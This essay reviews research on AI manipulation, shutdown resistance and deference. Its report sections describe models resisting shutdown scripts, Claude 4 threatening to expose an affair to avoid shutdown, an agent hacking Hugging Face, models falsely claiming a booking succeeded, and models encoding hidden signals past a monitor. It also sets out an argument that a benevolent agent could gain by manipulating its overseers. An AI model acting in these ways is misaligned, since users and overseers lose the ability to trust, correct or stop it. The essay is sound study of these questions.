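Asking questions can help a great deal when someone answers them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed important details from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete ones, and gave agents a tool to ask a simulated user questions. The table shows how often three of the models asked and how much the tool raised their success rate. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

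| Model | General tool-use tasks: asked | Gain (points) | Coding tasks: asked | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | +32 | 81% | +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | +32 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | +21 | 0% | −1 |

Sonnet gained as much as GPT-5.2 on the tool-use tasks while asking less often. Across all the tasks, a language-model judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the runs where it asked questions. Mirsky also warns that people may find frequent questions intrusive.

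How often a model asks questions also depends on what it believes about the user. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet in some runs that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and in others that she was a busy executive. Sonnet asked 266 questions when it was told the user was waiting and 124 when it was told she was busy, and the tool helped it less when it asked fewer questions. The agent needs to know very little about the person to adjust this way, and the operator can supply that information in a sentence.

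The timing of a question also matters, because asking which files to delete is of little use once the agent has deleted some of them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that, in 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's and Sonnet's first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. Pu and colleagues had recorded much higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same three models on tasks from the same collection. A model's tendency to ask evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

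Data from real use are somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to clarify a vague request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the reasons for stopping were classified by Claude itself.

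Designers can take the decision out of the model's hands. Ji and colleagues recommend that the harness require confirmation for irreversible or wide-ranging actions, and that the operating system block the most dangerous ones until someone approves them. These checks don't require a model of the operator, and the block works even if the agent doesn't cooperate. But they do require her attention, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. An operator who sees "Approve cleanup?" for the twentieth time that day may click yes without reading it, but "Backups, test copy or caches?" requires her to choose.

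## Whether a machine can avoid manipulating a person it does not model

An agent that asks its operator which files to delete can influence her answer by how it asks. If it lists the test copy first and doesn't mention that a colleague opened the copy yesterday, she may choose to delete the copy, as the agent already favoured, and it will then follow her instruction exactly. A stop command has the same weakness, because the agent can influence whether she gives it.

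A machine that models people can manipulate them more easily, which is why Kumar and Garrabrant thought a design that models people is close to one that manipulates them. But a machine with no model of people can't detect when it is misleading them. The database agent might show a green tick to mean that its process hasn't crashed, and the operator might take it to mean that the records are arriving intact. To notice the misunderstanding, the agent would need to model what she will conclude from the tick. The knowledge that helps a machine avoid manipulation therefore also helps it manipulate. Several proposals try to escape this dilemma by ensuring that the machine gains nothing from influencing the operator, so that it doesn't have to recognise manipulation.

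### What the definitions ask of a machine

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review earlier definitions of manipulation and find that these draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each element would require the machine to model people to a different degree.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Designers can look for this incentive in the training set-up, even if the machine doesn't represent anything. But a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a system without it could still manipulate someone by chance.

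Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. A machine that doesn't model how its words affect people can't plan to manipulate them, so under this definition it doesn't manipulate them intentionally.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a test of intent based on definitions by Ward and colleagues that refer only to behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently when that outcome was guaranteed anyway. In the example, a defender who is usually strong always stands his ground, even when weak, and an attacker attacks only if he sees a retreat. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would be willing to retreat when weak, so his bluff is intended to prevent an attack. A researcher could run this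 test on an AI without looking inside it, but to apply the test to its own plans, the AI would have to predict how the other side would respond.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a machine is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. To judge this for itself, the machine would have to represent what she knows about its influence on her, which is more than it needs to predict her next order. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two together too closely. A machine could manipulate a tired operator without hiding anything, for example by repeating the same warning until she gave in.

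Judging harm requires the most knowledge. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. To apply it, the machine would need to know what is good for her and how she would have changed on her own. A simple rule that any change in her is harmful would forbid telling her the news. Another definition, by Kenton and colleagues, relies on signs such as bypassed deliberation or faulty mental states. They acknowledge that it is broad enough to include a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

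A designer who wants the machine to regulate its behavior according to how it affects people's beliefs or reasoning has to give it a fairly rich model of people. The machine's incentives are easier to work with because people can find and change them from outside the machine.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Leaving out a model of the human offers little protection against manipulation if training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, and its earlier safety training had made it almost entirely well behaved in these settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

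In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather. It needed no information about any particular user to do this, because none of them could see the error.

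In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training had given it the part of a human model it needed for manipulation, although no designer had put it there.

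Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and simulated all the users, so the experiments don't show how often models manipulate people in practice. Still, the results show that a test on average users can miss manipulation aimed at a few.

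A milder case has since occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI reported in 2025 that optimising for user approval had made models overly sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell people what they wanted to hear. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites this as an example of a badly specified goal.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows where such an incentive comes from. It has separate kinds of node for the agent's decisions, its payoffs and everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its payoff.

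Suppose some records have failed to copy, and the database agent is choosing what to write in a progress report. The report affects what the operator believes about the migration, her belief affects whether she stops it, and stopping it affects the agent's payoff. The agent can therefore gain by changing what she believes.

Suppose finishing is worth 100 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0. An accurate report subtracts 1, because the agent has to check the copied records, and the operator stops the migration 30% of the time after reading it. A reassuring report subtracts nothing, and she stops the migration only 5% of the time. The accurate report is then worth 69 on average and the reassuring one 95.

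A designer could break the chain in two places. Indifference designs act near the end, using a correction term that makes a stop worth as much to the agent as finishing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose acting on the link between the report and the operator's belief. The agent's score then includes only the effects of its action that don't pass through her belief. To calculate the score, the designer holds her belief at what it would have been after some default action, such as sending an accurate report. Both reports therefore carry a 30% chance of a stop in the calculation.

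| How the designer scores the agent | Accurate report | Reassuring report | Reassuring report, with a penalty of 5 for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payoff | 69 | 95 | 90 |
| Indifference to being stopped | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| Operator's belief held fixed | 69 | 70 | 65 |

Either change removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the operator, because it no longer gains anything by influencing her. The agent still sends the reassuring report, because doing so saves 1 unit of effort and it has no incentive to avoid misleading her. The penalty provides that incentive, but in this example it works only when combined with one of the other changes. Alone, it is too small to outweigh what the agent gains by keeping her from stopping it.

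An agent that is indifferent to being stopped still has a reason to impress the operator if she can also give it more servers. Holding her belief fixed removes that reason too, as long as the report can affect her decision only through her belief.

Penalising inaccuracy doesn't require a model of the operator, since a checker can compare the report with the records. Nayebi's agent has a truthfulness payoff of this kind. But a true report can still mislead. For example, "No errors in the last hour" may be accurate even if thousands of records failed earlier. To rule out such reports, the agent needs at least a public standard of what a reasonable operator would conclude from them.

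Carey and Everitt want an agent to keep people informed enough to request shutdown when it would help. Hudson's transformation in *Corrigibility Transformation* doesn't add an incentive to do this. If the original goal doesn't reward keeping people informed, the transformed goal won't either.

### Using people without trying to change them

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate their method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person stayed on the path whatever it did, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. It doesn't use the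 person as a means to its goal, but nothing in its objective would lead it to pull the person out.

They recommend the method for "delicate" states, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. The method is safe only if such a state is also stable, so that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

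The paper's second experiment tested a case without stability, in which a simulated service recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific scoring slowed the change in their preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop the change. Even a system that picked articles at random caused some. An agent can therefore change people a good deal without any incentive to do so.

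The method also still needs part of the human model, to estimate what the person's beliefs or preferences would have been after the default action. The best version simulates how they would have developed under a trustworthy policy. A cruder version assumes they stay the same, which requires a record of the person's current beliefs or preferences but no theory of how the person reasons. Experiments generally can't determine these estimates when effects unfold over several steps, because nobody observes what would have happened along only some of the causal paths.

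Carroll and colleagues describe this approach as hiding an incentive, since the system optimises as if its outputs had no effect on part of the user. They contrast it with removing the incentive, for instance by limiting the system to actions that don't affect people.

### Short horizons and human foresight

An agent that plans further ahead has more opportunities to manipulate. It can spend a week building up an operator's trust and use that trust later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the benefit of such plans by training the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That alone would make it short-sighted, so an overseer also estimates how useful each action will be later and adds this to its reward:

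reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step's likely future value

The agent can still carry out long projects, but the foresight comes from the overseer. She gives no extra approval to a strategy she doesn't understand, so the agent has no reason to learn it, even if it would work.

In one test, a language model reviewing loan applications first rewrote each one to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model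 trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities.

The overseer must judge the action before seeing its outcome. When the researchers instead based approval on what a separate, fixed model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals returned. The model being trained had learned to influence the fixed model through tone.

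Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have one to control its current reward and approval. It can therefore gain by making today's action look better than it is, though not by flattering the overseer today so that she will approve its work tomorrow. This means MONA doesn't solve sycophancy. Liang and colleagues (2025) address sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an action before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues think this kind of feedback risks bringing back multi-step manipulation, and prefer to combine foresight with other ways of helping overseers judge single actions.

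A MONA agent is thus likely to learn a model of what its overseer approves of, the kind of model that Kumar and Garrabrant thought would weaken audits. Hudson's agent also considers only its immediate reward, but that reward comes from the AI's own prediction of how well its task would go. The agent therefore has no human rating to win, but it also has no overseer who could withhold approval from a plan she doesn't understand.

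MONA sacrifices some performance. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in advance, since the move baffled experts before they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient. They also note that removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may still pursue the strategies that the incentive encouraged for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

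### A benevolent agent and its overseers

Aaron Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint he revised with the help of AI reviewers, that an agent that cares about people can still have a reason to manipulate them. He distinguishes people's capacity to override an agent from their propensity to do so. An agent can leave the off switch working and still benefit if people become less likely to use it.

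Suppose an agent's goal is the total welfare of humanity, and full success scores 100. There is a 10% chance that its overseers will intervene, and the agent expects an intervention to lower the score by 20, so the possibility of one lowers the expected score by 2. If the agent could halve that chance by influencing the overseers, it would gain 1, or perhaps 0.5 after allowing for the effort and the risk of discovery. Unlike wiping out humanity, reassuring a few officials to get this gain wouldn't defeat the goal.

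Under this goal, manipulation might still count as a loss to the people manipulated. Clark answers that they are too few to matter. He estimates that at most about 20,000 of 8.1 billion people hold the veto, all at leading AI companies and their regulators. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by about 0.00025. About 40 million people would have to share the veto for the loss to cancel a gain of 0.5.

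Clark says this result holds only if the agent treats its goal and its own competence as settled, and so places no value on being corrected. The goal must also add up everyone's welfare with equal weight, and full success must be worth about as much as the population's entire welfare. An agent whose work would make only a small difference to the world has much less to gain. The argument also fails if the goal treats the overseers' autonomy as inviolable, or counts overseers losing control of an AI as a loss to everyone. Manipulating much of the public would itself reduce total welfare.

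Clark also does not show that manipulation would benefit the agent in practice. If an agent behaves well enough that people have almost no reason to override it, it has little to gain by manipulating them. He conjectures that agents with settled goals are the usual case, but concedes that current evidence counts against this.

To find out whether AI systems could follow the argument, Clark gave its premises to eight recent language models, ten times each. In 60 of the 79 answers he received, the model concluded that such an agent would have a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. This shows that current models can follow the reasoning, but Clark doesn't claim that it shows what any of them would do. A single AI model scored the answers.

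The condition about correction can give the agent a reason not to manipulate its overseers. Suppose it expects them to catch some of its mistakes. If it halves the chance that they intervene, it also loses about half the value of their corrections. In the example, manipulating them therefore does the goal more harm than good if those corrections are worth more than 1 to it in total, however few overseers there are. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more competent, much as the off-switch robot's deference weakens as it learns.

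An agent can also make a veto less likely by doing good work, so Clark needs a way to distinguish earned trust from manipulation, which he calls capture. His diagram runs from the agent's policy to its conduct, then to what the overseers observe, whether they veto, and how well the goal is achieved. A second arrow may run directly from the policy to what the overseers observe. The ordinary test for incentives can't separate the two cases, because honest work also affects the veto through what the overseers see. Clark therefore asks how well the agent's best policy would do if their observations had to be truthful. If it would do just as well, the overseers trust the agent for what it has done, but if it would do worse, it was benefiting from a false picture.

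This test compares the overseers' observations with the agent's conduct, so it doesn't require simulating how they reason. But it works only while they can judge what they see. If the database operator can no longer tell a sound migration from a failing one, her decision not to stop it isn't informed. Under Clark's criterion, that decision counts as capture even if the agent has never tried to deceive her.

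## What current language models show

Developers of general-purpose language models can no longer choose whether their systems model people. Some of the models in Trott and colleagues' study had learned to track beliefs from ordinary text, and assistants with a memory also collect facts about each user. But a model that understands people could still obey a stop order whatever it believes about the person who gave it. Few experiments cleanly apply the test described earlier, in which the order stays the same and only the model's beliefs about the speaker change. There is better evidence on what developers ask of their models, and on what some models did when a shutdown was about to interrupt their work.

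### Rules that turn on who is speaking

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and released the eighth version on 29 October 2026. The latest version keeps the chain of command, with five levels of authority, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026):

1. **Root.** These rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nothing said in a conversation can override them.
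2. **System.** OpenAI sets these rules and can vary them with the product or the user's age.
3. **Developer.** Companies that build on the models can change these.
4. **User.** The person in the conversation can change these, but only by saying so explicitly.
5. **Guideline.** These defaults give way when the context makes it clear that the person wants something else.

Instructions from a higher level of authority override those from a lower one. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later message also overrides an earlier one at the same level, and the model should default to inaction if two root rules conflict. The model's own earlier messages, the output of its tools and any quoted text have no authority by default. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the model should treat them as information about the page.

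A model can rank two messages by their role labels alone, without working out what either speaker wants. The application attaches a label such as "developer" or "user" to each message, and the model can't set it, so the label works much like an authenticated signal. But the signal is crude. When a developer uses a model through OpenAI's programming interface, the model cannot determine whether there is a separate end user.

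OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's reasons for this arrangement. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If the company trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf. This argument for deference would apply equally to a model with excellent judgment, because it concerns who is entitled to decide.

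### Rules that turn on what the speaker wants

The ranking determines which instruction applies, but the model still has to work out what the instruction means. In the 2025 version, a model should set aside an instruction that conflicts with the implied intent behind a higher-ranked one, or that it suspects is mistaken. The model can't determine from an instruction's label whether either rule applies. The second rule could also undermine deference. An agent that thinks its operator typed "stop" because she misread her screen could use the rule to justify carrying on.

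The 2026 version of the Model Spec calls for more interpretation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. The new version also limits what a model may do with that understanding. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

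Under this rule, the database agent could tell its operator what she had overlooked, but it could not treat its prediction that she would then say "carry on" as an order from her.

OpenAI applies the rule to a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake. Ordering immediately would ignore her earlier request, and refusing outright would apply it too strictly, so the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception or wait before deciding. If she confirms, it orders the cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model shouldn't ask if she wants cupcakes for her child's class. The model has to understand the purpose of her first request, but it uses that understanding only to decide whether to ask her.

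The same approach applies to what a model remembers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model can compare job offers using priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. It must also keep what she said separate from what it inferred.

The rules can be sorted by how much of a person the model must represent to follow them:

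| What the model must decide | What settles it | What the model must know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two conflicting instructions applies | The level of each speaker, then which message is later | Only the label on her message |
| Whether to pause, stop or accept correction | Whether the person has the authority | Her authority |
| Whether to drop a user-level default, such as objectivity | An explicit request | What her words ordinarily mean |
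| Whether to drop a guideline, such as avoiding swearing | Hints in the context, such as a request to talk like a realistic pirate | What she probably wants |
| What to do where the instructions are silent | Her apparent purpose, or her answer to a question | Her goals, and sometimes what she might regret |

thezvi objects that the lava cake rule gives the user too little power to bind herself. He thinks she should be able to lock herself out of an override, or at least make one a lot of trouble. The disagreement is about which decision to treat as final when a person has made two. OpenAI's answer, that the latest one wins, spares the model from judging which of them reflects what she really wants. thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a serious weakness in a document that relies so much on judgment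 about intent.

### The duty to accept correction

The most important change for deference is a new root-level principle on supporting human oversight and correction. The previous version, from August 2026, already instructed models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, the new principle requires a model to remain corrigible and to cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down. The model must follow instructions to pause or abandon a task. It may not, directly or indirectly, hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring. The duty extends to human control of future models.

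This covers much of what Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible agent in 2015. They also asked that the agent tend to repair broken safety measures, which is only partly matched by a duty to report signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour through proper channels where these exist. A model that disagrees with an authorised decision should use the same channels.

The principle also includes the claims that the model's judgment can be wrong even when the model is confident, and that this judgment doesn't take priority over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing the model. The first claim resembles Yudkowsky's idea of a flawed tool. The second is the kind of bar on reweighing orders that Raz described. The second is more useful for the database agent, because an agent that only allowed for its own fallibility could still overrule an operator it considered unreliable.

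Anthropic's constitution for Claude also gives human oversight priority, and lets Claude object to a stop order but not actively undermine the properly authorized people who give it. Both companies, then, expect a model to obey a stop order because the person giving it has the authority to do so, whether or not the model agrees with that person's reasons.

The documents differ more in what surrounds that rule than in the rule itself. thezvi describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, a gap he thinks may have widened. A model trained to have good values of its own will think orders are wrong more often, so its deference depends more on the priority on oversight. A model trained mainly on rules has fewer grounds for objecting to an order, but it may handle cases the rules don't cover less well.

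Both texts still require a model to interpret whether a decision is "legitimate" or a person "appropriately sanctioned", and a model looking for a way around an order could start by disputing either. Checking an operator's login would settle most ordinary cases, but it wouldn't help if someone had stolen the password or if an authorised employee were acting against the company.

Neither document is evidence of how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

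### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test so far of whether models resist shutdown. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they told each model that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

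OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs. Thorstad describes them as the most capable of the thirteen models. All three date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer models.

Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they specified that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

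Thorstad doesn't find the original resistance surprising, because the models had a task to complete and had no information that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that continuing would have caused no harm, that this is a single study of a single task, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only when someone has told the models to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, three of the thirteen models kept working in roughly nine runs out of ten. An operator who types "stop" in an emergency may not have thought to include a general rule about shutdown in her first message.

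The chain of command suggests another explanation for the OpenAI models' behaviour. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a user's request to solve some problems has authority, but a notice printed by a program does not. A model that applied this ranking strictly might work around the notice to finish the problems. o3 and GPT-5 complied almost every time when the user explicitly instructed them to, which fits this explanation but also fits others, including the simpler one that a direct request is harder to overlook.

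### Disobedience or misunderstanding

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether clearer instructions would help. Thorstad reports that they told three leading models to carry out the strengthened request by continuing to call the command for the next task, and that resistance then disappeared completely. This detail matters because, to let itself be shut down, a model had to do the same thing it would have done to continue working.

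The models also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That explanation should have made them resist more if they had been trying to preserve themselves, so the result is fairly strong evidence that self-preservation doesn't explain the resistance, at least in this task.

Explaining how to comply gives a model no new reason to stop, so if it then stops, its earlier resistance was probably due mainly to a misunderstanding. Giving a reason for the shutdown might instead persuade the model that stopping is sensible, in which case it would be agreeing with the order rather than deferring to it.

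Grok 4's results point to a third cause. Telling the model that shutdown could interfere with its task lowered resistance by only 5 percentage points, from 72% to 67%. Telling it that shutdown outranked every other instruction lowered resistance by another 65 percentage points. The model therefore seems to have already understood that shutdown conflicted with its maths task, and to have favoured the task until it was told which took priority. This is a failure to defer, but a one-sentence instruction could largely correct it.

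Some of the resistance therefore comes from misunderstanding, and some of the rest comes from the ranking of instructions, in proportions that probably vary between models. Thorstad concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them. Making requests clear is good advice, but giving reasons is a poor safeguard, because a person who has to stop an agent quickly may have no time to explain, and a deferring agent shouldn't need an explanation.

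These models did not have to work out what the person wanted in order to comply, but they did need to know which instruction took priority and how to follow it. A designer could supply both in advance, which supports the view that a stop command can work without a detailed model of the speaker.

### Whether the answer follows the instruction or the user

Sycophancy is a useful test of what a model's compliance depends on. Suppose a user asks for an honest opinion of her business plan, and the plan is bad. A model that follows the instruction will criticise it. A model that acts on what it infers she hopes to hear will praise it, and so disobey her. The two models behave identically when following the instruction also pleases the user, so a sycophantic model can look very obedient.

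Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's current rules, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give her the arguments of both supporters and critics. The response marked as bad slants the account towards her side without telling her.

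The example could be used as an experiment with almost no changes. The researcher would ask the same question each time and vary only what the model remembers about the user, so any change in the substance of the answer would come from the model's picture of her. Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in users who seemed gullible, would have failed this test. thezvi worries about what a model will infer from reading a document that has to include a warning against changing answers in this way. In his view, calling oneself a committed Democrat isn't an implicit request for biased coverage, and a model would treat it as one only if it put approval above everything else.

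Some changes in a model's behavior from user to user are harmless. When Pu and colleagues described the user as a busy executive, Claude Sonnet asked fewer questions, as a considerate assistant would. An experiment on deference would have to measure obedience separately from how the model speaks and how often it interrupts.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 tests in which an operator, always with the same authority, orders an agent to stop. In 100 runs, the agent's notes describe the operator as careful, and the agent stops 98 times. In the other 100, the notes say she tends to misread her screen, and the agent stops only 80 times. The 18-point gap shows how much the agent's obedience depends on its picture of her. An agent that obeyed her authority alone would show no gap, even if she really did misread her screen.

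Anthropic's best-known shutdown experiment resembles this design, though its purpose was different. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The threat relied on knowing what he would want to keep secret, so Claude's model of the supervisor gave it a way to resist him. To measure how much that knowledge mattered, one could remove the affair from the emails but keep the shutdown. If Claude then accepted shutdown, it would have obeyed only because it had nothing to threaten him with.

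Changing the emails or notes changes the text the model reads, which may affect its behaviour in other ways. A more direct method would be to find the model's internal representation of the user and alter only that. Potham and Harms propose using similar techniques on corrigibility itself, either by finding and strengthening the circuits that produce corrigible behaviour or by adjusting a model's internal activity to push it towards such behaviour. They have not yet reported results, so it remains unknown whether today's models have a separable mechanism for corrigibility.

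### Staying within authorised limits

An agent can escape a principal's control by resisting a stop order or by doing more than anyone authorised. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI's October update followed growing scrutiny after an AI agent hacked the company Hugging Face during testing. The incident showed that an advanced model may break rules or get round safeguards while pursuing the goal it was given.

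The new Model Spec gives several examples of such limits. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then keep to both, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

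The London rule separates a limit from the reason behind it. A value learner would have a reason to spend $4,050 if that would save its user a lot of trouble. An agent that defers would ask her first, because the limit is her decision even if the agent predicts she would agree.

An agent that exceeds its limits may have misjudged where its authority ended, or it may have known and gone further anyway. Testers could distinguish these cases by asking the model in a separate session, before it acts, whether the action is within its authority. Wrong answers would suggest that it needs clearer limits or needs to interpret them better. If it answered correctly and then exceeded the limit, more knowledge of what people want would help little.

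### What behaviour can't reveal

OpenAI admits that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This makes it hard to infer deference from a record of obedience.

One database agent might obey its operator's orders, while another does whatever it predicts she would order if she knew everything it knows. If the two behave differently in only 2% of ordinary tasks, there is a 67% chance that a test of 20 randomly chosen tasks will include no such case, and the agents will look identical. With 100 tasks, the chance is still 13%. Testers can tell the agents apart much more reliably by writing cases in which the order conflicts with what the agent thinks the operator would want.

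Potham and Harms propose a test of this kind. After training a model to be corrigible, the principal would give it detailed instructions for dealing with other people, then issue a new directive that contradicts them, which the model should follow. They also want tests that distinguish real compliance from deceptive obedience, which is much harder. A third agent might obey every order because it predicts that its testers want to see obedience. It would pass all the conflict cases, but its deference would depend entirely on its model of the testers.

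Such an agent would reveal itself only when it believed nobody was testing it. OpenAI's new rules address this by requiring models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. The stated purpose is to keep behaviour consistent, so that tests measure how models will behave in use. thezvi finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects should count too. A bigger difficulty is that models also have to learn this rule through training, and testers can check whether they follow it only by running more tests.

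Evidence about training itself is still limited. The experiments described earlier produced shutdown-neutral agents in small grid worlds, and Hudson got language models to stop disabling a monitor by changing their prompt. OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach its models the Model Spec's values and principles, and has promised to share the results. It has also released a small set of test scenarios designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. These scenarios can measure how often a model follows the rules, but not whether it would still follow them if it pictured the person giving the order differently.

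## What deference costs compared with value learning

A machine that defers gives up whatever it could have achieved by acting on better judgement than its operator's, while one that acts on its own estimate of what people want does harm when that estimate is wrong. Which loss is larger depends on how often people make mistakes, how accurate the machine's model of them is, and what is at stake.

### When the obedient machine does worse

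Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared the two approaches directly. In their model, a human supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Every action has measurable features, such as how fast it is or how much it disturbs customers, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them:

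value of an action = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + …

Only the human knows the weights. She usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake, especially when the options are close in value. An obedient robot follows every order. A value-learning robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best under that estimate.

Milli and colleagues prove that the value learner does at least as well on average as the obedient robot in every round, if its model of the human is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence. The proof relies on the value learner always having the ordered action among its options, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes.

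Value learning improves on obedience by combining evidence from many orders. If the database operator always prefers a quiet migration to a fast one but picks the wrong plan 10% of the time, an obedient agent will carry out the wrong plan in 10% of its migrations indefinitely. A value learner with a sound model infers her preference from the pattern of her orders and starts to correct her mistakes. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its eventual advantage, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence.

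A simulation of this used ten actions and ten features per round. The value learner used the weights that best fitted the human's orders. It earned more reward than an obedient robot and obeyed less and less as it learned.

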